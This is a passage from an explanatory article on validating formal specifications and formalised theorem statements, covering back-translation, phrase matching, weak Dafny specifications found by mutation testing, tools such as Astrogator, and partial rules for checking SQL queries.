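Translating a formal statement back into English can still help if someone compares the result with the original, but *FormalRx* (2026) warns that the translation can hide an error. For example, a model given the trivial version of the extreme value theorem might recognise the theorem it resembles and describe that instead. When Mohammad and Sheikh deliberately altered formal statements, comparing the back-translation with the original caught 58.9% of the alterations, with false alarms on 3% of the faithful statements. Asking a language model to compare the original and formal statements directly caught 63.3%.

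Equivalence is also harder to use for theorems than for queries. Any two provable statements trivially imply each other, so the faithful and trivial versions of the extreme value theorem are logically equivalent. Zhang and colleagues therefore required the proof of one statement to use the other.

### Matching phrase by phrase

Another approach is to link each phrase of the informal text to the part of the formal statement that expresses it. A phrase without a counterpart may reveal a missing condition. Feng and colleagues had four experts do this for 460 pairs of statements, along with the definitions and unstated assumptions each pair relied on. The experts also prepared a smaller set with that context removed. The whole job took about eight person-months, or two to three hours per item.

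GPT-6 Astra was the best of eight models at finding individual defects. When the researchers used its links to judge whether each statement was faithful, the verdicts were 93.1% accurate, averaged over faithful and unfaithful statements. But it found every defect in only 34.3% of the unfaithful statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more defects. A model like this could help a reviewer decide which statements to distrust, though a statement may still be wrong after the reviewer has fixed every defect the model listed.

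Feng and colleagues also gave the models statements without the surrounding text, so that some had more than one reasonable meaning. Astra classified only 28.2% of these ambiguous statements as undecidable. In most other cases it gave a definite verdict on every attempt, although it could judge both meanings correctly when the context made clear which applied.

### Proving a program and validating its specification

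A program specification states what a program should do. Verification shows that the program meets the specification, while validation shows that the specification describes what the user wanted. In Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, programmers write conditions that the output must satisfy, and a verifier tries to prove that the program satisfies them for every permitted input.

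Lahiri treats the user as the only authority on a specification because a team can test code against the specification but has nothing comparable to test the specification against. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*. Someone who asks a model to create a file may want it to have a particular owner and contents without saying so, and no software can check for unstated wishes.

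This is true of the final judgement, but software can still show that a specification is wrong when its consequences are ones that no user would want. Lahiri's main example is a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the common elements of two lists, a and b. Slightly simplified, it is:

```dafny
ensures forall x :: x in result ==> x in a && x in b
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] != result[j]
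```

The first line requires every element of the result to be in both lists, and the second rules out duplicates. Expert reviewers rated this specification "strong". But neither line requires the result to include the elements that the lists share, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass verification. Changing `==>` ("implies") to `<==>` ("if and only if") in the first line fixes this.

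The reviewers made the same mistake as readers of SQL who overlook a missing filter. Both conditions are correct, but a requirement is missing.

### Testing a specification with altered outputs

An automatic test found the fault by altering correct outputs and checking whether the specification rejected them. Suppose the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, so the correct result is 2, 3:

| Altered output | With `==>` | With `<==>` |
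|---|---|---|
| Empty list | Accepted | Rejected |
| 3 | Accepted | Rejected |
| 2, 3, 4 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 2, 3, 3 | Rejected | Rejected |

The original specification rejects half of the wrong outputs, and the corrected one rejects them all. The test needs no program, so a team can run it before anyone writes the code. It starts from correct outputs, which a user has to supply or approve, as in TiCoder, and alters them in ways that should resemble real mistakes. If the only alterations had been extra or repeated elements, the original specification would have passed.

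Another way to find weak specifications is to alter the program. Amaral (2025), in *MutDafny*, inserted faults into 794 real Dafny programs and looked for faulty versions that still passed verification. A manual review of some of these found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code.

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) extended this method to produce evidence that anyone can check. They call a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some input. Their evidence of weakness is a second program that also passes verification, together with an input on which the two programs give different results. One specification was for a program that counts how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but it required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original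 program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

One paper shows that a specification is strong by having Dafny prove, using only what the specification guarantees, that two runs on the same input must give the same output. It classifies 3,910 specifications from two benchmarks and finds that 16.3% of the existing labels were wrong. People had assigned 218 of the existing labels and got 20 wrong, 19 of them by labelling a weak specification strong.

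But a specification that allows only one output can still allow the wrong one. A specification that required the program to return the first list unchanged would be strong by this definition and completely wrong. The corrected specification for common elements is still weak because it accepts both 2, 3 and 3, 2, but that is a fault only if the user cares about the order. Users can learn from the tests what a specification permits, and then have to decide whether they want that.

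### When a specification is easier to check than the program

A good specification can greatly reduce how much people have to read. For example, the specification for a program that sorts a list only needs to require that the output be in order and contain the same elements as the input. These two conditions stay the same whether the program has ten lines or a thousand. Once a verifier has proved that the program meets them, the proof covers every list, including lists no tester would think to try.

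A specification can also let people review a program without technical knowledge. Councilman and colleagues built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring computers. The user confirms a short formal description that resembles ordinary English, and software then checks the generated code against it. For example, the correct way to install the Python package numpy differs between versions of Linux. Users would need to know the package names for each version to check the code themselves, but they can confirm the description just by knowing that they want numpy. On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones.

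The saving is largest when the result is much simpler to describe than the method of producing it, and when the description uses terms the reader already understands. In advanced mathematics, readers often don't know the terms. A one-line theorem may rely on definitions that rely on other definitions. In *MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026), a collection drawn from 103 graduate textbooks, these chains of definitions are 30 levels deep on average. They are about 6 levels deep in books on set theory and logic, and about 50 in books on Lie algebras or quantum groups.

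Readers can usually rely on definitions from an established library, but someone has to check any new definitions a model writes. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) therefore includes instructions for an AI audit to look for errors in the definitions as well as in the theorem.

The first condition fails when the complexity is in the rules. A complete specification for a payroll program would have to list every tax band, allowance and exception, and would be about as long as the code. Leaving some out would shorten it, but the proof would not cover the omitted rules. Silva and colleagues recount how researchers found such a gap in IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. When the researchers switched off the code that prevented duplicates, the system still passed verification.

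### Why SQL has no shorter specification

A SQL query is already a specification. It describes which rows to use and what to calculate, and the database engine works out how to do it. Nobody reviewing the query for Ana's average order has to read the engine's steps for finding and combining the rows. SQL users are therefore already spared much of the reading that verification would spare programmers. But because the query is itself a specification, there is usually no shorter formal document to check it against. A complete specification of Ana's average order would have to define the same joins, grouping and average as the query.

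Some programming tools put their users in the same position. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a tool in which AI agents translate the written standard for a network format into a specialised language, and a compiler turns the result into code with proven guarantees. It has produced verified code for reading 20 standard formats. Nobody has to review the generated code, but someone still has to check that the formal description matches the standard.

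Partial specifications could still help with SQL. The shop could adopt the rule that adding a cancelled order must never change total sales. Software could test any sales query against this rule by running it before and after adding such an order to a copy of the database. The test needs no reference query, and `SELECT SUM(price) FROM items` would fail it however long the rest of the report was. The rule is a single sentence that the manager could approve without knowing SQL. But it covers only cancelled orders, so a query that mishandled refunds could still pass until someone thought to write a rule for those too.
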